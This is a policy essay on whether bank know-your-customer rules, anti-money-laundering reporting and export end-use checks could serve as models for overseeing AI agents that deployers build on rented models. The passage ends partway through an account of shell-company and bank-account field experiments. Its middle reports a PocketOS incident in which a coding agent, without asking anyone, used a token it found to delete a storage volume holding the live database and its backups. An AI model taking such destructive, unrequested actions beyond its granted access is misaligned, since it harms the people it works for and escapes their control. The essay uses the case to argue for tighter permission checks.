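# Export End-Use Checks and Anti-Money-Laundering Rules as Models for Overseeing AI Agents

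## AI agents built by other companies, and the three older systems of checks

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a supplier to find out who its customers are and judge what risk they pose. Banks in most countries must follow such rules. Companies that export sensitive goods must similarly find out who will ultimately use the goods and for what. In 2024 the US government proposed a customer identification rule for companies that rent out computing power. Some researchers and policy writers want to apply parts of these systems to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step human direction. Their argument starts from the fact that the company that builds an agent often did not train the model inside it.

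### From the model to the end user

The chain begins with the developer, the company that trains a model and offers access to it. The best-known developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms that do it at five to ten.

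Most other companies rent access to a model that runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud company. Their software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an interface called an API. Some companies buy access directly from the developer, while others are customers of a reseller, often a large cloud company.

The business that builds on the rented model is the deployer. A model by itself takes in text and produces text, so the deployer makes it an agent by adding instructions, tools and permissions. The instructions set out the agent's job. The tools are software the model can call, for example to search a customer database or send an email. The permissions, usually granted as passwords or access tokens, determine which systems the tools can reach and whether they can only read data there or also change and delete it.

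Then an end user gives the agent a task. The deployer's software sends the model the task, the instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to use one of the tools. The deployer's software carries out the request and sends back the result, and the model picks a next step. This repeats until the task is done or somebody stops it. The developer's servers handle only text about the actions, which take place on other parties' systems.

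HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, has a product of this kind called Breeze. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, describes how HubSpot's business customers build agents by filling in fields in ready-made templates. The agents run on a model from OpenAI. They ask for approval by default, but a customer can set one to start by itself whenever a database record changes, and it can then run in the background without anyone's approval. Customers cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee everything they will use the agents for.

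That dependence is normal, since nearly all of the 30 agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The chain can also be longer than HubSpot's. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), several deployers may work on one system, in sequence or in parallel. End users know best what they will do with the system, but they may never hear of a weakness that someone earlier in the chain has found, and no one company has all the information.

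*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act distinguishes providers of models, providers of systems and deployers. Under the Act, a business that builds an agent for sale is usually a system provider, and the business that uses the agent is the deployer. One company often does both, so "deployer" below refers to either.

### What a test of the model can miss

Several developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which severe risks they test their models for and what they do when a model reaches a set level of danger. They began doing so voluntarily in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that most of the frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. Anthropic (2026) describes its own as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks;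 version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The frameworks mostly deal with dangers listed in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores frameworks item by item, gave one of them zero for identifying unknown risks because its developer had set out no procedure for finding them. A framework also covers the developer's own models but usually does not cover agents that other companies build on them.

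An accident in April 2026 shows why that can matter, even where nothing catastrophic is at stake. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live database in nine seconds. Jacobs relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. PocketOS was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During routine work, the agent hit a credential mismatch in staging, the environment programmers use for testing. Without asking Crane, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume turned out to hold both the live data and the recent backups, and Railway's API deleted it without requiring confirmation.

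The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reported that the data was eventually recovered, but advised some caution about the details because part of the story rests on the chatbot's own explanation of its behaviour. The important detail is the access token, which the agent had found among PocketOS's files and which allowed more than anyone at PocketOS had realised.

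An Anthropic tester with access only to the model might have found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes guesses when it should check. But the tester could not have found the token, the missing confirmation step or the backups on the same volume, because those belonged to PocketOS and Railway. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'* concludes that prompts can guide an agent, but permissions determine how much damage it can do.

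*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists "ambient authority leakage", in which an agent inherits credentials and network access from the environment it runs in, beyond the tools it was meant to have. The same list includes agents with more tools than their job requires, and sequences of tool calls that create a risk no single tool carries. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools made for agents, similarly traces earlier incidents to agents having tools for irreversible actions, such as sending emails and modifying databases. It recommends monitoring which tools are available to agents and whether critical organisations use them.

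Tests of the model are still useful. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that a developer can keep a model from reproducing sensitive training data or generating prohibited content more reliably than dozens of deployers can with overlapping safeguards. Developers can also attach tools to a model and test the combination, but they do this mainly for their own products. Staufer and colleagues found a safety document about the agent itself, as distinct from its model, for only four of the 30 agents, and all four (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) come from the company that trained the model. For 25 of the 30, they found no published results of internal safety tests. They worked from public information, so some companies may have tested more than they disclosed. Even so, they seem right to warn that regulators and buyers who read only the model's documents may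 be falsely reassured.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make a related argument against laws that single out models by their technical traits, saying that an AI system's capabilities and risks come increasingly from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They propose regulating large developers as companies, much as the law treats banks and insurers. Such a law could cover everything a developer does, but it would miss a small firm that builds a risky agent on a rented model unless the developer's duties included checking its customers.

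### The controls a developer already has

Developers have some control over deployers, starting with the contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to companies on the API, customers who get access through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and end users of products that use Claude. Anyone who builds or deploys an agent is responsible for what it does through tools, browsers and connected systems. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may not resell access without approval, and may not provide it to persons, countries or uses that US export and sanctions law prohibits. They must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and their use of the service.

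OpenAI has a similar agreement with its business customers. Under the May 2025 version, customers may build applications on the API and offer them to end users, but they are responsible for everything those users do in the applications. If a third party brings a claim against OpenAI over a customer's application, the customer must cover the cost.

Anthropic has a team that monitors traffic to its models for violations, and automatic safeguards can block some outputs as the model produces them. When the company suspects a violation, it may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or end the customer's access. OpenAI can respond in steps. It may ask a customer to cut off a single end user, cut off that user itself if the customer is slow to act, or suspend the customer.

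Developers can suspend companies by mistake. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts, which could appeal only through an online form. The company later got its access back, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system. That company was using Claude for its own staff, but if a developer mistakenly suspends a deployer, the deployer's customers lose their agents too.

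A developer can see the model's requests to use tools in its traffic, but it may not see what an access token permits or who the deployer's own customers are. If the deployer buys access through a reseller, the reseller may know the deployer better than the developer does. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer has no traffic to monitor and no account to suspend.

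Anthropic's contracts allow it to demand that a customer verify its identity and its use of Claude, but don't oblige it to do so. The older systems require checks, which is most of their appeal as models.

### Banks, exporters and cloud providers

Banks look for criminal money because people who profit from crime need accounts to pass off the proceeds as lawful income. A bank that knows its customers has some chance of noticing. The bank version of KYC is called customer due diligence. The bank identifies the customer and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company), asks what the account is for, and monitors it afterwards.

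Exporters look for forbidden users and forbidden uses. The same machine tool can make car parts in one factory and missile parts in another, so an exporter cannot judge whether a sale is safe from the item alone. The exporter also has to ask who will finally have the item (the end user) and what they will do with it (the end use). Officials sometimes inspect in person, before or after shipment, which is called an end-use check.

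In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a cloud rule aimed at foreign hackers and foreigners who train large AI models. Both groups can rent from American companies that sell infrastructure as a service, which means computing power, storage and networking on which customers run their own software. The rule would require these companies to keep a customer identification program, a written procedure for collecting and verifying customers' identities, as US banks already must.

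All three systems require private suppliers to check their customers on the state's behalf. The supplier already deals with the customer and can refuse the sale, whereas an official would have to start from nothing. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, gives an example of how this might apply to AI companies. A genuine security firm may have good reason to search a bank's systems for flaws so that the bank can fix them, but an unknown entity in North Korea should not get the same help. The two could send a model nearly identical requests, and the company could tell them apart only by knowing who the customer was. BlueDot Impact also notes that such checks would take companies' money and time, create barriers for some users, and reduce privacy by linking people's conversations with an AI system to their verified identity.

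A check on identity would have done nothing for PocketOS, an honest business with an ordinary purpose. A question about what its agent could reach might have. So a good deal depends on how a system of checks is put together, and five questions bring out the differences:

1. Whom does the supplier check? It may stop at the direct customer, or go on to the people behind that customer and to the customer's own customers.
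2. What does it ask? Names and addresses are fairly easy to collect. Purposes, tools and permissions are harder to describe, and harder again to verify.
3. When does it check again? A deployer can connect a new tool the day after its developer has approved the agent.
4. Whom does it tell? A bank must send the authorities a confidential report, called a suspicious activity report, when a transaction looks criminal.
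5. What happens when a customer refuses to answer or fails the check, and what happens to a supplier that never checked?

Anthropic's published terms illustrate how AI oversight works without any such duty. The account holder is responsible for everyone who uses the service through its account. Anthropic may ask about identity and use, and a customer that won't cooperate risks losing access, but the commercial terms don't require Anthropic to ask, list set questions, or set a date for asking again. Anthropic does monitor use continuously. For certain sensitive work, such as security research, customers can apply to a verification program and get adjusted safeguards. Anthropic commits to telling the authorities when it detects child sexual abuse material, activity that helps to produce or spread it, or a case where a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse or exploitation. Its usage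 policy contains no similar commitment for other kinds of violation.

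## Bank customer checks from 1970 to 2026: how they work

Until 1970, many American banks accepted large cash deposits even when the money looked criminal. That year Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, which required banks to keep records and send reports to the government. Under the oldest reporting requirement, a bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it seems suspicious. FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), a chapter of a bank regulator's examination manual, describes cash reports and suspicious activity reports as the main ways banks comply with the Act today.

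Investigators could learn from cash reports that somebody had deposited $50,000, but laundering the money was not itself a federal crime until Congress made it one in 1986. As Richards recounts in *A Brief History of the BSA* (2018), the 1986 changes also outlawed structuring, which means splitting cash into smaller amounts so that none triggers a report.

According to FinCEN's *BSA Timeline*, the Treasury created FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, in 1990, and Congress required banks to report suspicious activity in 1992. FinCEN now administers the Act and receives the banks' reports. The 1992 law also required banks to verify and record wire transfers, according to *Prepared Remarks of James H. Freis, Jr*, a speech by a former FinCEN director. A bank can produce a cash report by adding up amounts, but to call a transaction suspicious it needs some idea of what is normal for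 that customer. The duty to report suspicious activity therefore gave banks a reason to learn about their customers well before the law specified what they had to learn.

Other countries were building similar systems. In 1989 the G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force, which writes international standards against money laundering and assesses how well countries follow them. The standards have no legal force of their own, but the Task Force publishes lists of countries that fall short, which makes foreign banks warier of doing business there. Its Recommendation 10, summarised in *Tracking Financial Crime Through Code and Law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025), makes the main parts of customer due diligence an international standard.

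After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act. According to the Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), the Act required financial institutions to maintain anti-money-laundering programs that meet minimum standards. The Act also led to the customer identification program (CIP). The U.S. Treasury and the banking regulators proposed the details in July 2002 and completed them in 2003. Each bank writes its own program, which must suit its size, location and type of business.

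That still left a large gap, because a bank had to identify a company but not the people behind it. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), known as the Customer Due Diligence Rule, closed the gap, at least on paper. One of its examples is a 2013 indictment of 34 alleged members of Russian-American crime groups, some of whom allegedly moved millions of dollars in gambling proceeds through shell companies in Cyprus and the United States. Banks had until May 11, 2018 to comply with the rule.

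FinCEN also wanted a common rule because banks' practices differed widely, and some industry representatives said that a bank with thorough checks might lose customers to a bank with lax ones. An AI developer that questioned its deployers closely would have the same worry if its competitors asked nothing.

### A company opens an account

Suppose a software company wants its first account at an American bank. It has three shareholders, who own 60, 30 and 10 percent, and a hired chief executive.

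Before opening the account, the bank must first obtain the company's name, a physical address and an identification number (for an American company, its taxpayer number), under the customer identification rule on eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. An individual customer must also provide a date of birth.

Next the bank verifies what it has collected. It can examine documents such as articles of incorporation or a business licence, consult databases, or do both. It also checks names against the government's sanctions lists. The bank's written program must specify what the customer may do while verification is under way and, if verification fails, when to refuse or close the account and when to report the matter.

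Then come the owners. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, the current text of the ownership rule, has two tests:

- **Ownership:** the bank identifies every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25 percent or more of the company.
- **Control:** the bank identifies one individual with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive or the treasurer.

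In the example, the bank must identify the 60 percent shareholder, the 30 percent shareholder and the chief executive. It can ignore the 10 percent shareholder. If a holding company owned the 60 percent stake, the bank would also have to identify anyone who owned half of the holding company, because that person would indirectly own 30 percent of the customer. But if five people owned 20 percent each, none of them would meet the ownership test, and the bank would have to identify only the chief executive. A company therefore has between one and five beneficial owners for this purpose. A bank may identify more people if it thinks the risk justifies it.

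The bank must verify each owner's identity, and photocopied documents are enough for this. It doesn't have to verify the ownership itself, and may rely on what the customer says about who the owners are unless it knows of facts that would reasonably make it doubt the answer. So the bank checks the identity of the 30 percent shareholder but takes the company's word that the share is 30 percent. FinCEN argued in 2016 that even a false answer can help prosecutors prove unlawful intent and give investigators leads. That is a fair point, but a well-prepared liar can still open the account.

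Some customers are exempt from the ownership check, including regulated banks, companies with securities registered with the US securities regulator, and state-regulated insurers. For nonprofit corporations, the bank has to identify only the person in control. Some narrow types of account are also exempt, such as those that finance postage, insurance premiums or equipment. The exemptions for these three types of account do not apply if the customer can use the account to make payments to or receive payments from third parties.

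That last condition is useful for thinking about AI agents because it depends on what the customer can do with the account. A comparable rule for deployers might require little information about an agent that can only read a product catalogue, and much more once the agent can send money or delete records.

### Purpose, expected activity and risk

The bank also has to understand the nature and purpose of the relationship. It might ask the software company what it sells, in which countries, and roughly how much money it expects to receive and send each month. The bank uses the answers to build a customer risk profile, which FinCEN defines as information gathered at account opening and used as a baseline for judging later activity.

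American law leaves much of this to the bank. The profile can include things that are obvious from the type of customer or account, so a bank does not always have to ask separately about purpose. Banks often rate customers as low, medium or high risk, but the 2016 rule doesn't require ratings. This freedom is based on the principle of risk-based due diligence, which says that a bank should spend more effort on customers who are more likely to launder money. A local bakery gets a few routine questions, while a company that wires large sums through several countries may have to explain where its money comes from and supply supporting documents.

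After opening an account, the bank compares its activity with the baseline. The 2016 rule does not require the bank to collect all the customer's information again on a regular schedule. The bank must update its information when normal monitoring finds something relevant to the customer's risk, such as a large unexplained rise in activity, cross-border transfers for no apparent reason, or signs that the company has changed hands.

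Such a system depends on the bank seeing the change. A bank sees new payment patterns because the payments go through it, but wider permissions on a deployer's access token might never show up in a developer's traffic.

### From an alert to a report

FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, part of the manual that US bank examiners share, explains how banks find unusual activity. Staff may notice odd behaviour at the counter or in an account, and police inquiries may also alert the bank. If a bank receives a grand jury subpoena about a customer, it should review the customer's account, but the subpoena alone does not require it to file a report.

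Most large banks also use software. A simple filter might list cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, or deposits of around $3,000 that total $30,000 within 15 days. More advanced systems compare an account with its own past or with similar customers. The manual warns against relying on an account's past alone, because a customer can behave oddly from the start. Its example is a check-cashing business, which should normally withdraw cash to pay the people who bring in checks. If the business has always deposited large sums of cash, those deposits will look normal compared with its own past.

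An alert begins an investigation. An employee reviews the customer's profile and transactions, and perhaps outside sources, then recommends whether to report. Many alerts have innocent explanations, such as an inheritance or the sale of a house. A designated person or committee makes the final decision. The bank does not have to prove a crime or even identify which one took place, since that is the job of law enforcement. According to the manual, the decision is subjective, and examiners should judge mainly whether the bank has a sound process. They should not criticise a bank that followed its process and decided not to report, unless the failure to report is significant or the bank acted in bad faith.

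The duty to report depends on the amount and on what the bank knows:

| What the bank has found | Smallest amount it must report |
|---|---|
| A crime involving abuse by the bank's own insiders | Any amount |
| A crime for which the bank can identify a suspect | $5,000 |
| A crime for which it cannot identify a suspect | $25,000 |
| A transaction that may involve laundering or another illegal activity, seems meant to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or has no apparent lawful purpose | $5,000 |

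The $5,000 rule for suspicious transactions also covers those that are unusual for the customer, if the bank has looked into the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. The customer's answers at account opening matter most here, because a $40,000 transfer to a machinery dealer is ordinary for a factory but strange for a nail salon.

According to eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank has 30 calendar days to file a report after it first detects facts that may justify one, or up to 60 if it has no suspect. The period starts when the bank, on reviewing the activity, knows or has reason to suspect that it meets the legal definition, not when the software raises an alert. For urgent matters, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. These deadlines suit a system that mainly produces evidence for investigators,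 but they would be far too slow to stop an accident like the one at PocketOS.

The bank may not tell the customer about a suspicious activity report. It also may not disclose that no report exists, because if banks did so whenever it was true, a refusal to answer would reveal that a report had been filed. If a private litigant subpoenas a report, the bank must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN. The bank keeps a copy of each report and the supporting documents for five years.

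In return, the law protects the bank and its staff from being sued for making a report or for not telling the customer about it. This protection also covers voluntary reports on smaller sums. Without it, a bank that reported an innocent customer might have to defend itself in court, so cautious lawyers would advise banks not to report. An AI developer that reported a deployer to the authorities would want similar protection, particularly if its contract promised confidentiality.

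A report does not require the bank to close the account. Investigators sometimes want it kept open so that they can watch the money, and the manual advises banks to get such requests in writing, but the decision remains the bank's. The bank should also have a procedure for customers it reports repeatedly, including criteria for ending the relationship.

### What banks can tell each other

Launderers can spread their transactions across several banks so that no single bank sees the whole pattern. Section 314 of the PATRIOT Act created two channels to deal with this.

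Under section 314(a), FinCEN sends banks the names of people and companies that investigators suspect of laundering or terrorist financing. The banks search their records and reply if they find a match. Section 314(b) allows banks to voluntarily share information directly with one another. A bank first registers with FinCEN and checks that the other bank has registered too. The two can then exchange information about customers they suspect of laundering or terrorist activity, and the law protects them from liability for doing so. They may use what they learn to decide, for example, whether to file a report or to open or keep an account.

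The ban on disclosing reports still applies, so a bank cannot give another bank a copy of a report it has filed. It can share the underlying facts, and the two banks can use them to prepare a joint report. AI developers face a similar problem, because a deployer that one developer suspects and cuts off can apply to another. Copying only the customer check, without information sharing, would not prevent this.

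### Banks that serve other banks' customers

A company in Nairobi wants to pay a supplier in Ohio in dollars. Its local bank has no American branch, so it keeps an account at a bank in New York, which moves the dollars on its behalf. This arrangement is called correspondent banking. The New York bank has the Nairobi bank as its customer and has never dealt directly with the company whose money it is moving.

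The PATRIOT Act deals with this mostly by requiring the New York bank to examine the Nairobi bank. The New York bank must consider the Nairobi bank's business and markets, the account's purpose, how well the home country supervises its banks, and what it knows about the Nairobi bank's anti-money-laundering record. It must also review the account periodically. It may not hold an account for a shell bank, which has no physical presence anywhere, and must take reasonable steps to ensure that the Nairobi bank doesn't use its account to serve one.

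For some riskier foreign banks, such as those with offshore licences, the American bank must also find out whether they provide accounts to other foreign banks. If they do, there could be two or three banks between the American bank and the person who sends the money. If the American bank cannot complete its checks, it needs procedures for refusing the account, suspending transactions, filing a report or closing the account.

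The New York bank does not have to check the Nairobi bank's customers, because American banks generally have no such duty, as the Treasury and the US banking regulators confirmed in 2016. If a payment looks strange, the New York bank can ask the Nairobi bank who is behind it and why. The American authorities can also demand records from the Nairobi bank, and if it fails to comply, they can order the New York bank to end the relationship within ten business days. This is a powerful threat because a bank that loses its dollar account loses a good deal of business.

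Under the ownership rule, an American bank can rely on another institution's ownership check if the two share the customer and the reliance is reasonable. The other institution must have a federal regulator and be required to run an anti-money-laundering program. It must also sign a contract that requires it to certify every year that it is carrying out the program and will do the checks.

These arrangements are the part of banking most like the AI supply chain. A developer that sells access through a cloud reseller is in roughly the same position as the New York bank. It knows the reseller but handles requests from businesses it has never checked. It could ask how the reseller chooses and monitors customers, require a yearly certificate, and cut off a reseller that would not answer questions. But banks can rely on one another partly because government examiners visit them, and resellers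 of AI models have no equivalent examiners. A developer would have to examine resellers more closely itself, or a law would have to assign the job to someone.

### Identity data that moves with the payment

The other device for chains is the travel rule. When a customer sends $3,000 or more, the sender's bank must include in the payment order the sender's name, address and account number, the amount, the date and the recipient's bank. The bank must also include the recipient's name, address and account number if it has them. Each bank in the middle must pass on what it received. A separate rule covers which records the banks must keep. The Financial Action Task Force has a similar international standard.

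The travel rule lets a bank in the middle of a payment chain check the sender's name against a sanctions list, even though it has no relationship with the sender. It also lets investigators trace a payment without asking each bank in turn who the previous one was. The weakness is that the whole chain depends on the first bank's identity check, because a middle bank in the United States passes on the information it receives but has no general duty to repeat the check. The required data also identify the parties without explaining what the payment is for.

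In 2020 FinCEN proposed lowering the threshold from $3,000 to $250 for payments that begin or end outside the United States, and joined the Federal Reserve in proposing the same cut for the recordkeeping rule. The agencies have now dropped both plans. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that the withdrawal took effect on November 9, 2026, after nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters feared higher costs for small institutions and trouble for people who send money to relatives abroad. Others wanted the threshold raised because inflation has greatly reduced the value of $3,000 since the figure was set in 1995.

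The law requires banks to pass on customer information with transfers above $3,000, even when they worry about revealing their customers to a competitor. An AI version of this rule could attach a deployer's verified identity to every request that passes through a reseller. Software could do that cheaply enough, but resellers might not want to show their customer list to a developer that also sells directly.

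### The changes of 2025 and 2026

US regulators have spent the past year or so trimming duties that they think produce paperwork. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve, FinCEN and other regulators published answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) explains that, under one answer, a transaction close to the $10,000 cash threshold does not require a report by itself; the bank also needs some information that the customer is trying to avoid the reporting rules.

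Another answer dealt with customers a bank has already reported. FinCEN had suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and banks and examiners came to treat the suggestion as a duty to review the customer again after each report. The regulators said no such duty exists. Banks still have to monitor the account in the ordinary way.

FinCEN relaxed the ownership check in February 2026. Until then, a bank had to identify and verify a company's owners every time the company opened a new account. Cleary Gottlieb's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements* (2026) explains that a bank can now limit the check to when a company opens its first account, when the bank learns facts that cast doubt on what it was told, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. NCUA's *FinCEN Order Amends Requirement to Identify and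 Verify Beneficial Owners*, a notice from the regulator of credit unions, adds that the relief is optional, so an institution can keep to the old practice.

In April FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programs, replacing a 2024 proposal. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* reports that banks would have to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. The proposal would also give FinCEN more say over enforcement. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions* reports that other bank regulators would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant action against a bank.

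The most recent proposal, dated November 17, 2026, would amend the Customer Due Diligence Rule itself to include the February relief. It would also confirm that banks can ask for more information about beneficial owners, and specify which details they must collect. The Treasury describes the extra questions as a way to reduce risk or address supervisors' concerns (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*, 2026).

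WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the extra questions concern immigration status and permission to work, where other risk factors warrant them. Banks also could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. Both changes implement an executive order from President Trump. WilmerHale welcomes the end of repeated checks, which it thinks had little value, but warns that Congress, the states or a later administration may examine why a bank collected immigration data and whether it passed the data on. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

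A government could take the same kind of interest in an AI company's customer files. Once suppliers must collect information for one purpose, the government can add questions that serve another.

The United States has mostly given up a second source of ownership information. A law enacted in January 2021 required many companies to report their owners to FinCEN. Sanneh (2026) points out in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* that the administration eliminated most of this reporting but kept the banks' duty to ask customers who owns them. The final rule took effect on August 14, 2026, according to *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*, a list kept by NASCUS, an association of state regulators. Banks can therefore no longer expect a broad federal register to check a customer's answers against, and they rely more on what the customer tells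 them.

Regulators have both proposed and withdrawn plans for overseeing digital money. In June they proposed a CIP for companies that issue payment stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar (FinCEN, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026). In October FinCEN (2026) withdrew two other plans. One would have imposed recordkeeping, verification and reporting duties on certain transactions with cryptocurrency wallets that no financial institution holds for the user. The other concerned services that mix different people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from.

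The European Union is moving towards more detailed rules. In 2024 it adopted a single regulation on customer checks, most of which will apply from July 10, 2027, and created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt. The regulation gave the Authority until July 10, 2026 to send the European Commission draft standards on what information firms must collect in ordinary, simplified and enhanced checks, and which sources they can use to verify it.

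The EU regulation also uses a 25 percent ownership test, but it is more explicit than American law about purpose. Where necessary, a bank must find out the economic reason for the relationship, the amounts the customer expects to move, and where the money will come from and where it will go. The bank must also update the customer's file at least every year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for everyone else. Scheduled updates can reveal a change that monitoring has missed, though even a year would be a long time between checks on an AI agent.

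## What bank customer checks catch and what they miss

It is hard for outsiders to tell how well bank customer checks work, because banks don't publish their customer files and launderers who pass the checks have little reason to disclose it. Three political scientists tested the checks by applying as customers.

### Buying a company without showing a passport

Shell companies have no business of their own and exist to hold accounts or property. Most are lawful, but if nobody can trace a shell company's owner, investigators who follow criminal money to it can go no further. Under the Financial Action Task Force's standards, authorities must be able to find the real owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firm that set up the company asked its customer for identification.

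For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 incorporation firms in 182 countries. The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted a company and some confidentiality, and who asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. In the baseline version, the consultant lived in a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In the corruption version, the consultant advised on government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan. In the terrorism version, the consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a profile that international guidelines treat as a sign of possible terrorist financing. Other versions mentioned legal penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the emails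 to firms at random, so any large difference in the replies must come from the wording.

Firms that followed the standard would have asked for a certified copy of a passport or similar photo identification. In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents at all. One firm offered to set up an anonymous company for a customer with the terrorism profile for an extra $25.

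These are the results for the international sample, which included only 63 American firms, as percentages of the emails sent:

| Version of the email | Emails | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 44.9 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 16.5 | 8.7 |
| Corruption | 429 | 53.6 | 8.4 | 15.2 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| Terrorism | 425 | 58.1 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 11.1 | 5.4 |
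| Legal penalties | 383 | 49.6 | 7.6 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 7.6 |
| Extra payment | 381 | 49.9 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 17.6 | 6.0 |

Firms were less likely to reply to customers who showed signs of corruption, but those that replied were no more careful. Among the firms that answered, 34 percent asked the baseline customer for certified identification and 33 percent asked the customer from a corrupt country. The terrorism email reduced offers of an anonymous company, largely because fewer firms replied.

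Silence is hard to interpret. The team later asked the silent firms whether they were still in business, and 91 percent of those in the international sample ignored that harmless question too. Most of them probably just don't answer such emails. But the baseline and terrorism emails went to similar firms, and the terrorism emails went unanswered 13 percentage points more often, so that difference must be a reaction to the customer.

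Differences between countries were larger. On average, a customer would have to approach about eight firms in rich countries before one offered an anonymous company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered one. In a separate sample of 1,722 American firms, only ten asked for certified identification. An international standard called for such checks, but the United States did not regulate these firms or require them to follow it. Several places that did regulate incorporation firms had nearly perfect records.

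Firms that read about the international rules in an email were no more likely to follow them. But when the email to American firms mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, enforced disclosure, the share that offered a company without requiring identification fell from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. Firms seem to respond more to a regulator they know than to an international standard, which is a reason to doubt that an international code on customer checks would change much at AI developers if no national regulator enforced it.

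The team asked for offers but bought nothing, so the experiment measures what firms said they would require. A firm that asked for a passport might still have accepted a forged one. The emails are also more than a decade old, and some countries have changed their rules since.

Even a genuine passport can belong to someone who doesn't control the company. In their later book on the experiment, Findley and colleagues describe a cargo plane that Thai special forces seized in 2009 with 35 tons of North Korean weapons on board. The company that hired the plane had one director, Lu Zhang, a cook at a Burger King in Auckland. An incorporation firm had paid her $15 a time to sign documents, and she knew nothing about any weapons. A check on the director would have found a real person, though she had given a false address, for which a court convicted her.

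### Asking banks for an account

Banks are more heavily regulated than incorporation firms, so one might expect them to check customers better. To test this, the same researchers registered companies in several countries and requested accounts from about 5,000 banks, approaching each bank three times. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an early version of the study, reports 15,563 requests, 22.7 percent of which received replies. The researchers also wrote to roughly 7,000 intermediaries that help customers open accounts.

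This time the customer was honest. Every company was a consultancy that belonged to one of the researchers, and the emails described its work truthfully. The researchers changed three things:

- **Place of registration:** Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk baseline. Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested corruption, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles suggested tax evasion, and Pakistan suggested terrorist financing. Other companies were British or American.
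- **Wording:** some emails mentioned identification rules or penalties, and some insisted that the owner's identity stay secret.
- **Money:** the stated revenue was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

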